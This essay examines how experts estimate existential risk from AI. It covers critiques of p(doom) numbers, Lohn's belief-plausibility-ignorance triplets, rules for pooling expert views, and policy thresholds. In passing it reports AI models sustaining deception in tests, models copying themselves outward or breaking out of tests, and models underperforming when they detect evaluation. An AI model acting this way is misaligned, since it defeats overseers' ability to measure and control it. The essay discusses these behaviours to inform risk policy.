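Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction from AI has no reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases from which forecasters could start. In their view, the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, don't help predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

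Even thousands of past cases may not be enough to estimate the risk of extinction. titotal used a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, which found a clear relationship between the number of deaths in an attack and how rare attacks of that size are. Extending this trend to the whole human population gives a chance of about 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this result seriously, because the trend held over about a thousandfold increase in death toll and would have to hold over a further ten-million-fold increase. A very slight bend in the line would make the answer at least 1,000 times lower.

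Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, and physicists can calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has an equivalent theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far less secure than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address whether people could control such an AI. Carlsmith's six premises have the form of a deduction, but he relied on his own judgment to give each one a probability.

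That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the written reasons of participants in the 2022 tournament and found speculation instead of the quantitative models they had hoped for. One idea was that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipe out humanity.

A good overall forecasting record is little evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to estimate how many forecasts it would take to reveal that skill. Suppose the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Forecaster F always reports the true probability. Forecaster G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so F is better.

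They differ only on events with a true probability below ε = 0.01, which make up a fraction ε of the total. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, F's expected lead on those events is roughly ε. Averaged over all events, the lead is roughly ε², or 0.0001. But luck makes an average over N forecasts vary by about √(0.1/N), and the lead shows only once this variation is much smaller than ε². That requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 100 million. Under squared error, the lead is roughly ε³, and the number of forecasts needed rises to about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

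These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck on ordinary events hides the difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, most of that luck would cancel out. By a rough calculation with the logarithmic score, detecting the difference would then take on the order of a thousand questions about events with a true probability below 1%, rather than a trillion. The conclusion still holds, because nobody has a thousand such questions about AI with known answers, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

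Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of who chooses to become an AI researcher or a forecaster. They add that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who answers 0% for something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to answer near the top of their range.

The argument about the penalty is weaker than it looks. A forecaster who finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally believable gets the best expected score by reporting their ordinary mean, about 3.4%. That is much higher than the middle value of 0.1%, but it is the right probability for someone with those beliefs.

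They also wrote in 2024 that anyone who must trust somebody should trust forecasting experts over AI experts. But on the tournament's few AI questions with known answers, the AI experts have since done better than the superforecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of how little a number can convey is Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. She described her p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic, but they would use that label only for a number about a thousand times lower.

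### Why others want the numbers anyway

Defenders of forecasting reply that a government that declines to put a number on the risk still has to judge its size. If it spends $10 million a year on AI safety instead of $10 billion, it is acting as if the risk were small or hard to reduce. Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgments themselves when they write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident about this if nobody can estimate the risk.

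Their partial answer is that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. This is a reasonable political principle and doesn't require a probability. It works well when waiting for proof does little harm. If people could prove the danger only by suffering it, the principle protects freedom, but nobody has estimated how much harm would result.

Numbers also help people find out what they disagree about. Two people can both call extinction from AI "unlikely" when one means 20% and the other means one in a million. The organisers of the 2023 project learned by comparing numbers that the two sides disagreed about the effects of powerful AI and not about its arrival.

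Probabilities have been informative about events that seemed unique at the time. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and reached 70% on February 11, 2022, while some commentators were still confidently predicting an invasion and others were confidently ruling it out. Russia invaded on February 24. This is a good argument that unique events can have useful probabilities, but it applies less to extinction, because forecasters on Ukraine could watch troops gather at a border and knew of many earlier invasions.

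Uncertainty about a risk isn't a reason to assume that it is either small or large. titotal imagines a man called Ed who is asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't erupt, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Anyone who reasons like Ed about AI will also end up with a figure of a few per cent, whatever the true risk is.

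Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a problem that affects both sides. Policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, but people give a p(doom) without stating what they assume about efforts to prevent a disaster. For asteroids, we can calculate what the risk would be if nobody tried to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a product that people will buy.

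The MIT panel's paired estimates, with and without extra safeguards, come closer to what a government needs, although the safeguards were vague.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that nobody should treat the 3% or the 0.38% as a measurement, and that a burdensome law needs reasons that the people it affects can examine. They don't show that the risk is negligible. Their opponents show that someone has to judge how serious the risk is, and that numbers make such judgments easier to compare. But a single number doesn't show how much its author knows. Two people can both say 25%, one after studying a well-understood process and the other with almost no idea.

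### A die with three unseen faces

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) proposes a way to restore the missing information. He starts from a distinction that risk analysts make between chance and ignorance. Someone who rolls an ordinary die knows what is on all six faces but can't predict which will come up, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know what is on the faces has epistemic uncertainty. Looking at the faces would remove the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatoric uncertainty.

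Most real cases involve both chance and ignorance. In one study that Lohn cites, AI models kept up a deception about 85% of the time. That frequency describes chance, and researchers can measure it more precisely by running more tests. But nobody knows when a future model would start deceiving people outside a test, or how society would respond. Lohn thinks this kind of ignorance makes up most of the uncertainty about existential risk from AI.

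He illustrates the mixture with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. You can now give three different answers about whether the next roll will be a star:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the evidence supports a star? (Belief) | 1 face certainly has a star | 1/6, about 17% |
| How much remains after removing the evidence against a star? (Plausibility) | All but the 2 blank faces might have one | 4/6, about 67% |
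| What is the probability of a star? | 1 of the 3 faces you have seen has one | 1/3, about 33% |

Unlike Belief and Plausibility, the probability depends on a guess about the unseen faces. You get 1/3 if you assume that the unseen faces are like the ones you have seen. If you instead give each unseen face a 50% chance of having a star, you get (1 + 1.5)/6, or about 42%. Neither assumption is wrong, but a person who announces only "33%" leaves out which one they used.

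Belief in an event and Belief in its opposite don't have to add up to 100%. In Lohn's example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder, which gives 80% Belief that he is guilty. The other 20% is the chance that the witness is unreliable, which isn't evidence that the man is innocent.

### What 25% can mean

To apply this to AI, Lohn describes an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one, written [C, N, I]. C is the expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is the certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. For the die, with a star in place of a catastrophe, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I, or 1 − N. Lohn calculates the probability from the evidence alone, as C/(C + N).

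The concerned participants in the 2023 project began with a median of 25%, and very different triplets give that figure:

| Triplet | C/(C + N) | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25/1 = 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001/0.004 = 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

An expert who gives the first triplet claims to know everything relevant. In this expert's view, the future is like a roll of a four-sided die with catastrophe on one side, and more research won't change the odds. A policymaker who trusts this expert should decide now whether a 25% chance is acceptable.

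An expert with the second triplet has almost no evidence either way, and what little there is favours safety by three to one. A single good study could move the estimate almost anywhere, so research and easily reversed precautions are both valuable to this policymaker. But ignorance doesn't justify waiting for the research before acting, because a catastrophe remains almost entirely plausible.

Lohn adds that some people may say "25% probability" when they mean Belief. Their triplet might be [0.25, 0, 0.75], which means they see a fair amount of evidence for a catastrophe and none against it. This view is much more alarming than the other two.

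Under the same method, two groups can give very different probabilities and still have the same Belief in catastrophe. In the 2023 project, the sceptics started at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%, a 250-fold difference. If the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they would disagree only about how much evidence there is against a catastrophe. Lohn doesn't claim that they thought this. The participants' reasons, such as the extinction of other species after humans arrived, suggest that the concerned group also saw more evidence for a catastrophe, but nobody asked the questions that would settle it.

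### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% confident that a catastrophe will happen and expert B is 20% confident. To combine these estimates, Lohn first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If the rest is ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. He multiplies each part of A's triplet by each part of B's and adds the products that support catastrophe: both experts support it (0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03), only A does (0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12), or only B does (0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17). The combined Belief is 0.32, higher than either expert's own, because each has contributed evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it. Plausibility is 100%.

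If each expert puts the remaining weight on no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Now the experts can contradict each other, and the conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.

There are two common ways to deal with the 0.29 of conflict. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

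An analyst might also think that the experts are only 30% reliable. The analyst then multiplies C and N by 0.3 and assigns everything else to ignorance, so A becomes [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and B becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The results for all three readings are:

| What the experts' remaining confidence means | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
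| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Dempster's and Yager's rules treat the experts as independent sources, so combining two opinions that lean towards safety makes safety look more certain than either expert thought. That is wrong if the experts have read the same papers and talked to the same colleagues, as AI experts often have. Logarithmic pooling, which is meant for this situation, multiplies the two experts' values for each part of the triplet, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to one, so the answer stays between the two opinions.

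### What the method can't do

The most serious problem, shown in the table, is that the combined Belief of two experts who said 15% and 20% ranges from 3% to 32%, depending on choices the analyst made for them. Lohn agrees that this is an important shortcoming and that no rule for combining estimates is always best. Asking the experts for their full triplets would remove some of these choices, but the analyst would still have to choose a rule.

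Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when experts strongly disagree. In an example adapted from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one expert gives a 99% chance that AI will bring prosperity and a 1% chance that it will bring stagnation. Another gives a 99% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of stagnation. Stagnation is the only outcome both consider possible, so the rule discards the others and makes stagnation 100% certain, although both experts thought it very unlikely.

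The formula for turning a triplet into a probability, C/(C + N), has a similar weakness. Someone with the triplet [0.01, 0, 0.99] has very little evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, yet the formula gives a probability of 100%. With no evidence either way, the result is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

A high Plausibility is also easy to misread. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may lead to more aggressive policy. But any danger that people know little about will have a high Plausibility, and a government can't take drastic action against all such dangers, so Plausibility is a poor way to rank risks.

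Finally, experts still have to invent the numbers. They have less practice with Belief than with probability, and nobody can check whether a Belief of 0.1% was right. Lohn says his main aim is clearer communication about risk, rather than accuracy. His simplest and most useful suggestion is that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe happening, which is worth doing even if nobody multiplies the answers.

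### Deciding without an agreed number

Governments have to act while experts disagree, and there are several ways to do so without first settling on a probability.

Policymakers can choose policies that make sense across the whole range of risk estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the existential risk were negligible. Better computer security, for example, protects hospitals from ordinary criminals and would also make it harder for AI agents to break out of a test.

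The objection is that this test rejects any policy that is worthwhile only if the risk is high. Suppose a policy costs 1% of a country's income and cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%. Somebody who believes those figures would consider it a bargain, but it fails the test because it would waste money if there were no risk. The reader who questioned their confidence also pointed out that a good policy should work out well if the risk is high, too. Policies that pass the test are a sensible place to start, but they could be far too weak.

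Governments and companies can also set thresholds for action by agreeing in advance what they will do if a model passes a certain test, such as copying itself to outside computers. People with very different estimates of the risk can accept such a rule, because the sceptics expect that it will never apply.

Some kind of government intervention is now a realistic possibility. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order would not have counted toward the forecast because both models had already been released.

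Thresholds depend on tests, and a model may perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested. The people who set a threshold also need a rough estimate of how dangerous a model is once it crosses it, which raises the same disagreement about risk in more technical terms. Saeri and colleagues call their own figure of 10% a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. They note that slightly different definitions of severity could move some risks from one side of it to the other.

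The strictest option is to set a limit on tolerable risk and require developers to show that they stay below it, as regulators do with dams. The limit for human extinction would have to be very low, because with 8 billion people alive, even a one-in-a-million chance per year is equivalent to 8,000 expected deaths a year.

If we spread the estimates for 2100 evenly over the years, the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 49 in a million per year and the AI experts' 3% to about 390 in a million. Even the 2023 sceptics' 0.12% comes to about 16 in a million. So groups whose estimates differ by a factor of 170 would agree that the risk is above the limit, and the government wouldn't have to decide which of them is right.

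But no company could prove that it meets such a limit, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give for distrusting the estimates. In practice, the rule would ban the most advanced AI. A ban also has downsides, including any medical discoveries it delays, and one country's limit wouldn't apply in other countries.

A limit also gives whoever words the question great influence over whether the risk appears to exceed it. titotal quotes the figures for AI from the "1 in X" experiment by Karger and colleagues. The public's median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 2% in the usual format and 1 in 30 million in the "1 in X" format. Spread over the years to 2100, the first estimate is about 260 times a limit of one in a million per year, and the second is more than 2,000 times below it.
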